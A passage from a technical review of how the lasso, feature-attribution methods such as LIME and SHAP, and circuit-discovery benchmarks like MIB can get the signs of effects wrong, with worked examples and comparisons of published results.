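The estimate for x₃ is positive at every penalty between 0.17 and 2.83. Its sign is wrong because x₃ fails the size requirement. For the signs (+, +, −), C_SS⁻¹ s equals (15, 15, −21), so the third estimate would be −0.5 + 21λ, which is negative only if λ is below 1/42, or about 0.024. The irrepresentable condition is not violated, since there are no irrelevant variables.

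At λ = 0.5, the lasso detects all three variables and reverses one sign. If we add seven variables that are unrelated to y and to the first three, their estimates are all zero, so a ranking by absolute estimate has an AUROC of 1.0. The predictions also explain 92 percent of the variance of y.

In this example, the lasso can have high power and still get a sign wrong, because the error comes from the penalty and the correlations. The estimates in the table are what the lasso would produce with unlimited data at each fixed penalty, so at λ = 0.5 a large enough sample would almost always detect x₃ and give it the wrong sign. Replication Index objects that a method with high power will rarely get signs wrong, which is true when the errors come from sampling noise.

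In principle, a researcher can avoid the error by lowering the penalty as the sample grows, but in a realistic sample this may let in irrelevant variables. With 1,000 observations and noise of variance 1, as in Zhao and Yu's simulation, the covariance between an unrelated variable and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.032. At a penalty of 0.024, each unrelated variable would have a roughly 45 percent chance of entering the model. A penalty high enough to exclude most of them would set the coefficient of x₃ to zero or reverse its sign.

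Another remedy is to use the lasso only to select variables, then re-estimate their coefficients with less shrinkage. Liu (2026), in *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*, proves that such a second step improves predictions when the penalty is large compared with the noise. Whether it also corrects signs depends on which variables the lasso selected. At λ = 0.5, an ordinary regression on the selected variables recovers (2, 3, −0.5) exactly, since there is no noise. At λ = 2.75, the lasso selects only x₃, and an ordinary regression gives it a coefficient of +2.83. The share of variance explained rises from 5 to 81 percent, but the coefficient still has the wrong sign and is 34 times larger than the lasso's estimate.

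The positive estimate is good enough for forecasting, because observations with a higher x₃ do have a higher y on average. But if the coefficients describe causes, raising x₃ by one unit while leaving x₁ and x₂ alone will lower y by half a unit. Researchers who patch or steer a single component want to know the result of that kind of change.

### Accurate estimates and thresholds

The lasso's estimates can be close to the true coefficients even when some of their signs are wrong. For the true coefficients (2, 3, 0), the estimates are (1.7, 2.7, 0.3) at λ = 0.1 and (1.97, 2.97, 0.03) at λ = 0.01. The total error shrinks with the penalty, but x₃, whose true coefficient is 0, always has a small positive estimate.

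Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, proved that the sum of squared errors in the lasso's coefficients can approach zero as the sample grows, even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Under their conditions, the lasso selects all the variables with sufficiently large effects, and any irrelevant variables it selects have small estimates. If the number of variables is fixed, they essentially require only that no variable is an exact combination of the others. With more variables than observations, they also limit how nearly small groups of variables can duplicate one another.

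Researchers can then recover the signs by setting every estimate below some threshold to zero. With the estimates (1.7, 2.7, 0.3), any threshold between 0.3 and 1.7 works. Meinshausen and Yu showed that the thresholded lasso is sign consistent under weaker conditions than the ordinary lasso, as long as the real effects are large enough to stand out from the errors.

Tardivel and Bogdan found exactly when this approach works for large effects. They call a set of coefficients identifiable if every other set that gives the same predictions has a larger sum of absolute values. If the true coefficients are identifiable and the nonzero ones are large enough, the lasso's estimates are lowest for variables with negative effects, higher for irrelevant variables, and highest for variables with positive effects. A suitable threshold then recovers every sign, but no threshold can do so if the coefficients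 are not identifiable.

The difference between the two conditions can be large. In one simulation, Tardivel and Bogdan used 100 observations of 300 independent variables. The ordinary lasso could not recover the signs once more than about 10 variables had real effects, but the thresholded lasso could recover them with up to about 25. With 20 real effects, the ordinary lasso almost never found all the signs, whereas the thresholded lasso did about 95 percent of the time when the effects were large. To choose the threshold, they added artificial variables with no effect on y and measured how large the estimates for those variables became.

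Thresholding can remove small false detections, but it cannot correct a large estimate with the wrong sign. For the true coefficients (2, 3, −0.5) and a penalty of 0.5, the lasso estimates are (0.5, 1.5, 1.0). A threshold of 0.75 would remove x₁, which has a real positive effect, and keep x₃ with the wrong sign. Tardivel and Bogdan's guarantee does not apply because the effect of x₃ is too small relative to the penalty.

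Other methods change how the lasso selects variables. Zou's adaptive lasso gives each coefficient its own penalty, usually lower if a first estimate was large, so it shrinks strong effects less. In Tardivel and Bogdan's simulations, it recovered the signs less often than the thresholded lasso. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) repeat the selection on random subsamples and prove that a randomised lasso can select the right variables even where the ordinary lasso cannot. Repetition alone would not be enough, because at λ = 0.5 the ordinary lasso would give x₃ a positive sign in almost every large subsample.

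These results also connect errors of size with errors of sign. An estimate can have the wrong sign only if its error is larger in magnitude than the true coefficient. If a method's largest error is 0.2, its estimate of every effect larger than 0.2 in magnitude must have the right sign. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because one estimate can be far off even when most are accurate.

### What carries over to interpretability

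Some interpretability methods use the lasso penalty. LIME and ContextCite, which score how pieces of an input affect an output, can fit a lasso to a model's outputs on many altered versions of the input. Researchers also use the penalty to train some probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input) and many sparse autoencoders.

For methods that fit a regression, getting signs right depends heavily on how researchers collect the data. If they remove pieces of the input at random and independently, the candidates are correlated only by chance. The irrepresentable condition then holds easily, and if the effects are additive, shrinkage will not reverse a sign. Activations recorded on ordinary text come with no such guarantee. For example, two attention heads may be active on the same sentences, one promoting a behaviour and the other weakly suppressing it. A penalised regression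 could then give the suppressing head a positive coefficient, as happened with x₃.

Removing components at random still requires enough runs. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) simulated 50 observations of 1,000 or 10,000 independent variables and found that a few unrelated variables together could closely match any given one by chance. A language model may have thousands of components to test, so an experiment that tries only a few dozen combinations of removals would have the same problem.

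Whether the lasso gets signs right also depends on the choice of candidate variables. In *On Consistency of Signature Using Lasso*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied regressions on numerical summaries of time series. Researchers can calculate these summaries under either of two mathematical conventions, which produce different correlations between the summaries. One convention made the lasso more reliable for series close to a random walk, and the other did so for series that tend to return to an average. By the same reasoning, regressions on neurons and on sparse autoencoder features could differ in how reliably they recover signs, even when both use activations from the same model.

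The guarantees carry over much less well, because they assume that y is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. Neural networks often break this assumption. In the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda studied, for example, later parts of a model compensate when researchers remove a head. The effect of removing one head then depends on which other parts are still working, and a linear regression can only estimate the average effect across those conditions.

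The theory also assumes one fixed set of true coefficients, many of them exactly zero. The assumption of exact zeros is easier to relax, and *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* allows those coefficients to be small instead. A sign that changes from one prompt to another, as in Rana's forbidden-word experiment, is harder to handle, because a single coefficient cannot correctly describe both the prompts where the effect is positive and those where it is negative.

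In activation patching, researchers change one component and measure the result directly, usually without a regression, so correlations between components cannot cause the errors they cause in the lasso. The irrepresentable condition therefore cannot be used to check patching results, but it is relevant to methods that infer many effects at once from a limited set of model runs.

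## Explanations that score input features

A feature attribution method gives each input feature a positive or negative score for one prediction. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the features might be income, debt and age, and a positive score would mean the feature pushed the model towards rejection. Users can therefore read a direction from each score. By 2022, researchers were separately measuring how well methods agree on direction.

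*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. If the simple model is a linear regression, with or without the lasso penalty, its coefficients are the feature scores.

*ContextCite* (2024) uses a similar idea to find which parts of a supplied text a language model relied on for its response. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), ContextCite divides the text into pieces called sources and repeatedly removes random sets of them. Each time, it measures the probability p that the model would still give its original response and converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear model better. It then fits a linear model, using lasso, to predict this value from which sources were present. Each source's score is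 its weight in that model, so a positive score means the source made the response more likely.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) follows this recipe, keeping or removing each source with equal probability and setting the lasso penalty to 0.01. Because the removals are random, the lasso should not reverse any signs if the sources' effects add up. The penalty also shrinks the weights only slightly. The variable marking whether a source is present has a variance of 1/4, so each weight moves towards zero by 0.01 divided by 1/4, or 0.04.

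Regression weights differ more from the effects of removing a source when those effects aren't additive. Suppose two sources state the same fact, and the converted probability is 1 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing one source from the full text changes nothing, but the regression gives each a weight of about 0.5, because the other source is missing in half of the runs. The weight is correct as an average over random removals, but it poorly predicts the effect of deleting only one source.

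Two other common methods compare the input with a baseline, such as an average or all-zero input. SHAP scores each feature by how much the output changes when the feature's actual value replaces its baseline value, averaged over every order in which the features could be replaced. Integrated gradients averages the output's slope with respect to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value.

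### Agreement on features and on signs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature-scoring methods in their work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 19 considered opposite signs on a top feature a disagreement. One recalled a loan denial where one method gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one. But 24 thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable, since LIME reports regression coefficients while SHAP's scores add up to a prediction.

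Krishna and colleagues therefore defined measures that ignore exact sizes. Three of them compare the k features with the largest absolute scores in each of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign and in the same position.

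Suppose two methods explain why a model rejected a loan, and k is 3.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Debt | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Age | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Savings | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both methods have income, debt and age in their top three, so feature agreement is 1. Only income has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. Signed rank agreement is 0, because income is first under A and second under B, while age is third under both but with opposite signs. Savings doesn't count because it is outside the top three.

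Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods on tabular, text and image data. Agreement was highest on images, where LIME and a sampling version of SHAP scored patches of each picture, with feature agreement of 0.95, sign agreement of 0.92 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. For a news article classifier, signed rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, and 86 percent of responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or no solution.

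Sign agreement depends on both direction and which features the lists share, because a feature missing from one list counts as a failure. For lists of five features, a value of 0.2 could mean that they share one feature and agree on its sign, or that they share all five and disagree on four signs. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement separates these cases by giving the proportion of shared features whose signs match. For the image data this proportion is about 97 percent, so most of the disagreement was about which patches mattered and in what order.

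### Scoring against known coefficients

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) used the same measures to compare explanations with a known truth. In one test, they explained logistic regression models, whose coefficients show how each feature affects the prediction. The table gives their results for HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants. The last column is calculated from the other two.

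| Method | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Common features with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.076 | 51% |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.195 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.205 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.910 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

SHAP's sign agreement was low, at 0.195, entirely because it chose different top features from the true ones. Every top feature it shared with the truth had the right sign. Random scores got half the signs right, as expected. Sign agreement therefore adds almost nothing to feature agreement in this test. However, a logistic regression is about the easiest model for a method to get directions right on, because each feature's effect has the same direction for every input.

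The benchmark's use of coefficients as the truth also explains much of the ranking, because it favors methods that report coefficients over methods that report contributions. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its baseline, so a feature with a large coefficient gets a small score if its value is close to the baseline. Integrated gradients normally includes the same multiplication, but its perfect match with the coefficients suggests that OpenXAI left it out.

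OpenXAI also includes synthetic data, where the truth is a list of ones and zeros marking which features influence the label in each cluster of examples. The list doesn't record direction, even though the weights that generate the labels have signs. Agarwal and colleagues made the features independent because an accurate model may otherwise rely on a feature the designer considered irrelevant but that is correlated with a relevant one. The benchmark would then penalise an explanation for describing the model correctly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids this problem by defining the truth as each feature's contribution to the model's own prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

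### The impossibility theorems

A user who reads a positive score for income may conclude that raising income a little would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many methods this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorems cover every method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

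- A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

They assume that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

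Suppose a user tries to tell from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Under these assumptions, the user's lowest probability of answering correctly across rising models and their lowest across falling models add up to at most 1, which is the total they would get by flipping a coin.

Two models with a single feature x show how the proof works. The current input is x = 0 and the baseline is x = −1. The first model outputs x. The second outputs −x when x is above −0.5, and below that its output falls in a straight line from 0.5 at x = −0.5 to −1 at x = −1. Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so any complete method must give x a score of +1 in both. Yet raising x slightly above 0 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

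The general proof does the same for any behaviour and any score. It keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until the average output over the baseline gives the desired score. With many features, linearity reduces the problem to a single feature's function. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can then have identical scores, so no rule based on the scores can tell them apart. The argument involves no sampling noise, so computing the scores more precisely would not help.

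Bilodeau and colleagues accept that any short summary of a complicated model will be the same for some other model, but stress that the two models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. The theorem concerns the worst case, but they also proved a result about averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score at x = 1 and the slope have different signs 25 to 50 percent of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. This family is too simple for the main theorem to apply, and the exact rate depends on how they chose to draw the models.

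Attribution scores might still predict the direction of effects in trained networks, so the researchers tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average above or below the current value. They checked how well the attribution scores predicted this direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

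A defender of SHAP could also reply that, in the example with two models, +1 is the correct change in output when x moves from −1 to 0, and the error comes from using it to predict the effect of a small increase above 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly traces disagreements between methods to choices such as the baseline and the path from baseline to input. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would improve their chances.

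Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. A plain gradient works if the change is small enough. For larger changes, a user can run the model on many altered inputs, but this takes a lot of compute when several features change together. In one example with ten features, they need about 20,000 runs to detect over 90 percent of models that are sensitive to a small change. Finding the direction of a single feature's effect takes far fewer runs, and their own measurements used 20 altered inputs each.

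### Why agreement is not correctness

SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on the falling model above because completeness forces both to give a score of +1. Both scores would mislead a user who wanted to know what happens when x increases. Methods that share an assumption can share an error, so a sign agreement of 1 between them does not show that the signs are right.

Researchers can increase agreement between explanation methods without checking any explanation against the truth. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks with an extra penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which were not part of the penalty, it rose from 56 to 79 percent.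 The researchers did check that the explanations still gave low scores to random features added to the data, which tests detection but not direction.

Disagreement between explanations can also be misleading. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained many networks that differed only in their random starting weights and had nearly equal accuracy, then applied the same explanation method to each. In half the cases, disagreement was notably higher when they required matching signs than when they compared only the top features. Both explanations could be correct, because the networks may use the same feature in opposite ways.

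### Recent benchmarks with a known truth

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so they could calculate the correct signed score for each feature. They graded most of their tabular tests by mean squared error, which combines errors of sign and size.

Lee and colleagues tested LIME with and without the lasso. On a network that computes a weighted sum, ordinary LIME had an error of 0.000 and the lasso version 0.005, as expected from shrinkage. On networks where some features cancel the effects of others, the lasso version did better, with an error of 0.092 compared with 0.179. The sampling version of SHAP that Krishna and colleagues also used had an error of 0.470 on those networks, but the score doesn't show whether it reversed signs or only misjudged sizes. Lee and colleagues already know the true signs, so they could report sign errors separately with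 little extra work. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also constructs data with a known truth for each example. It grades methods by rank correlation, overlap among the top features and the share of the score that falls on irrelevant features, but doesn't score direction separately.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored direction separately in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained two classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, and used attribution methods to score the classifiers' inputs. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely it was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

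For the classifier with a hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed moderately to strongly on which features were important, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured effect sizes were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the signed effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

With a linear classifier, the best method depended on the property being scored. SHAP had a correlation of 0.26 with the sizes of the effects and −0.05 with the signed effects. The classifier's own weights had a lower correlation with the sizes, 0.10, but a much higher one with the signed effects, 0.41.

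Averaging probably explains part of SHAP's failure to predict the direction of effects. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean on the test reviews and its mean on 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so this difference is mostly noise and can easily have either sign. Another weakness of the comparison is that the scores explain the classifier, while the measured effects come from GPT-2, which may use the features differently.

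Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared averaged SHAP scores with scores for individual reviews, this time by removing features that were active in each review. For the classifier with a hidden layer, the averaged scores predicted the sizes of the effects better, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08. However, the averaged scores correlated negatively with the signed effects (−0.44), while the individual scores had a weak positive correlation (0.09). A benchmark that scored only size would therefore have ranked the averaged scores higher, even though they pointed the wrong way more often.

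## A circuit benchmark with three different scores

Nobody has a complete list of the edges behind any behaviour of a real language model, so a benchmark can't check a proposed circuit against one the way it can check explanations of a logistic regression against its coefficients. Researchers usually test the circuit as a whole instead, by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a standard version of this test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit track has three scores. A method that gets the sign of an effect wrong can lose points on one, lose nothing on another, and gain on the third if the circuits are chosen in a certain way.

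### Running a model on its circuit alone

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the rules for a competition run on the benchmark. There are four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task from Zhang and Nanda's experiments, where a sentence about John and Mary should end with "Mary".
- Arithmetic asks for sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits.
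- A simple multiple-choice task asks for the colour of an object that the prompt has just described.
- ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, divided into easy and challenging ones.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model answers at least 75 percent of the task's questions correctly. This leaves eleven pairs if addition and subtraction count as one task.

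Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt, an altered version that usually has a different right answer. To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but patch every edge outside the circuit with its value on the counterfactual prompt. They then measure m, the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is

[m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

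where the empty circuit has every edge patched. Suppose m is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit. A circuit with m = 1.5 then has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does, and anything above 1 means that it prefers the right answer more strongly.

A method can be good at finding small circuits and poor at finding large ones, so the competition tested nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's edges. Participants could upload either a numerical score for every component, from which the organisers took the highest-scoring ones at each size, or a list of the components in each circuit. A list has no signs, so it can't be checked for the direction of each component's effect.

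Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that make a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

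If faithfulness never rises above 1, the two areas add up to 1, so CMD adds no information to CPR. The two scores give different information only when a circuit overshoots, meaning that its output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does. The simplest way to build such a circuit is to leave out components that suppress the right answer.

### What a sign error costs

Suppose a model has ten components whose effects on m add up. Two components raise m by 3 each, one lowers it by 2, and seven do nothing. If m is zero for the empty circuit, it is 4 for the full model. A method scores the components, and the benchmark builds circuits of every size from one to ten by adding components in order of score. Averaging over the ten sizes gives simple versions of CPR and CMD.

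| What the method reports | Order of components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs right | Signed score | 1.375 | 0.425 |
| The suppressor as a promoter | Signed score | 1.025 | 0.075 |
| One promoter as a suppressor | Signed score | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Any of these | Absolute score | 1.025 | 0.075 |

CPR does penalise sign errors when components are added in order of signed score. A method that gets every sign right adds the suppressor last, so faithfulness stays at 1.5 for most circuit sizes. If a method reports the suppressor as a promoter, the suppressor enters the circuit early and CPR falls by 0.35 points. Reversing the sign of a promoter lowers CPR by 0.65 points.

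Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that they computed CMD from the absolute values of the scores, as Mueller and colleagues had done. This discards the signs before the benchmark builds any circuit, so all three methods in the table get the same CMD. If the signs were kept, CMD would reward the first error described above, because adding the suppressor early brings the circuit closer to the full model. Using absolute values makes sense for CMD's purpose, since a full account of the model has to include its strong suppressors, but it gives a method no credit for identifying which components are suppressors.

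Finding a suppressor can even make CMD worse. Suppose six components raise m by 1 each and a seventh lowers it by 2, so m is again 4 for the full model. A method that ranks components by absolute score adds the suppressor first. Its smallest circuit has a faithfulness of −0.5, which rises to 1 as the other six components are added, and its CMD is 0.75. A method that misses the suppressor and adds it last has a CMD of 0.32. If the model also has more than six components with no effect, the second method does worse, because its circuit overshoots at many more sizes before the suppressor is added. Real models have many edges with little effect on any one task, so the penalty for finding a suppressor should matter mainly for small circuits.

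A circuit can have a CMD of zero at some size and still be incomplete. If three components have effects of +4, +1 and −1, a circuit with only the first has a faithfulness of exactly 1, because the missing promoter and the missing suppressor cancel out.

### Negative name mover heads

The best-known suppressors in a language model are two attention heads in GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) found them in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that introduced the IOI task. To find heads that directly affect the model's final prediction, they replaced only the part of each head's output that goes straight to the logits with its value on a sentence with different names. They then measured the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

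The difference fell sharply for a few heads that attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers because they raise the logit of the name they attend to. The difference rose for two other heads, which also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss on text where the obvious name is wrong.

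Zhang and Nanda used these two heads to compare output measures, and they could barely detect one of the heads when they measured probability. MIB measures a difference in logits, so a method tested on it can in principle find both heads.

Whether it should include them in a circuit depends on the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the name movers contribute 5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers take away 2, leaving 3 for the full model. A circuit with the name movers alone has a faithfulness of 5/3, or 1.67. By CPR it beats a circuit with all the heads, which has a faithfulness of 1. It does perform the task better than GPT-2, but as a description of GPT-2 it is worse, because it lacks two heads that strongly affect the model's answer. (In the real model the heads' effects don't simply add, partly because backup heads compensate when others are removed.)

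### How far circuits overshoot

Overshoot on IOI appears to be large. Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 2.30 for exact edge patching with GPT-2 small, which means that the method's circuits recover more than twice the full model's effect, averaged over circuit sizes. Exact edge patching measures each edge's effect by intervening on it, so errors in estimating single edges can't explain the excess. Choosing edges that promote the right answer and leaving out those that suppress it would produce this result, although interactions between edges probably contribute too.

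Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, one of the faster methods, has a CPR of 3.20 and a nearly perfect CMD of 0.04 on IOI with Gemma-2. A single series of circuits could not get both results. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so it can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. If the average faithfulness is 3.20, CMD must be at least 2.20. The two results must therefore come from different circuits built with the same method, as one would expect if CPR uses signed scores and CMD uses absolute ones. Together, they don't show that the method finds circuits that are both strong and accurate.

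In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared two recent methods on MIB. Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of components damage the behaviour most when patched together. The other, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), patches everything outside the circuit during training, much as the faithfulness test does. To measure how much of CPR comes from overshoot, they divided the area under each faithfulness curve into the parts below and above 1. MAttr had the higher CPR, and most of its lead came from the part above 1.

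The result reversed on CMD. The sum of 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were 0.24 and 0.92. Random rankings of edges have an average CMD of about 0.72 in the results of Arad and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whole components instead of edges and used different test questions. The comparison with JuntaLearner may also be unfair to MAttr, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues appear to have scored one set of MAttr's released circuits on both measures, whereas the older methods on MIB could use a separate ranking for CMD.

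However, CMD does not always detect overshoot. In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one faithfulness curve shows the behaviour recovered from the smallest circuits onwards. In another, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1 percent of the components, then rises above 1. The second curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, because each gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. The range from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as the range from 50 to 51 percent, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. A mistake about the few strongest components may therefore barely change either score.

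Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, spaces circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and counts any faithfulness above 1 as 1. They used it to test how much the sign of a score matters. For three standard methods, they ranked the attention heads once by absolute score and once by signed score, and averaged the results over fifteen model-task combinations. "Removal" in the table is the share of the behaviour lost when they patched the circuit itself, also capped at 1.

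| Method | Faithfulness, absolute | Faithfulness, signed | Removal, absolute | Removal, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each head | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Both rankings use the same numbers, so the gains come only from keeping the signs. For EAP, keeping the signs raises the removal score by almost half. Knowing which heads promote a behaviour therefore helps someone who wants to switch it off.

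These results don't show that the signed circuits resemble the full model more closely. Because of the cap, a circuit isn't penalized for overshooting when it lacks suppressors, but it loses points whenever suppressors pull it below 1. Signed rankings also failed badly in some cases. In the worst of the fifteen, removing the heads to which EAP with integrated gradients gave the highest signed scores produced an average of −0.03, so the model did slightly better at the task without heads that supposedly promoted it. The signs may have been wrong, or other heads may have compensated.

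### AUROC on a known circuit

The best possible faithfulness for a circuit of a given size is unknown, so it is hard to say how well a method could score. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a fifth model with a known circuit, taken from *InterpBench* (2024). To make such a model, researchers write a small algorithm as a graph and assign each step to a part of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. During training, they repeatedly replace a step's value in the algorithm with its value on another input, make the matching replacement in the transformer, and penalise the transformer if the two outputs differ. They also replace activations in the parts with no assigned step, so that the transformer learns not to use those parts for its output.

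The result is a list of which edges belong to the circuit and which don't, and AUROC measures how well a method's scores separate the two groups. The list doesn't record whether an edge raises or lowers the output measure, so AUROC can't reward a correct sign. As in the ten-component example, the sign can still affect the score through the ranking. Suppose a circuit has four edges, three of which suppress the right answer, and six edges outside it have no effect. A method that measures all ten effects perfectly has an AUROC of 1.0 if the benchmark ranks absolute scores. If the benchmark ranks signed scores, the three suppressors come last, and a circuit edge outranks an outside edge in only 6 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25.

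An AUROC below 0.5 could therefore come from an accurate method whose signed scores rank suppressors last, or from a poor method that gives its largest absolute scores to edges outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues describe the score as an AUROC over the edges at many circuit sizes, which could mean ranking edges by signed or by absolute scores, so a low value alone is not evidence of sign errors. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.44 in the published results, although a random ranking should average 0.5. The shortfall may be due to chance or to how the benchmark approximates the area, and it suggests caution about differences of a few hundredths.

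The best method also depends on which of the three scores is used. The table compares four versions of edge attribution patching. The CMD and CPR values are averages over the eleven combinations of model and task that Arad and colleagues report. The random CPR comes from Edin and colleagues, who used a different set of test questions.

| Method | AUROC | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
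| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| EAP, comparison with average activations | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, comparison with counterfactual prompts | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.30 |

Of the four methods, the one with the lowest AUROC, 0.71, has the best average CMD and CPR. The version that compares each edge with its average activation has the second-highest AUROC and by far the worst CMD and CPR. All the AUROC scores come from one small model that researchers trained to contain a tidy circuit, so the disagreement may come from the model as much as from the score. Still, a high AUROC on this model is a poor guide to how well a method's circuits reproduce the behaviour of the other four models.

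### The 2025 competition and later results

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the competition, which was part of the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models. One team averaged the edge scores of four existing methods. This hybrid had or tied for the highest CPR on all three combinations the team entered, including 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2 small. Another team scored whole paths through the network instead of single edges. Its method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 small but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5, not far from the random score of 0.72. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" because the best method depends on the score.

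In later work, Edin and colleagues adjust the gradients to account for components that compensate for one another, and report the best results to date on the circuit track. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. RelP replaces a network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it computes gradients. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then found MAttr ahead on CPR and their own method ahead on CMD. These papers compare different sets of methods, and a method can lead on one score while trailing on another, so anyone who calls a method "state of the art on MIB" needs to name the score.

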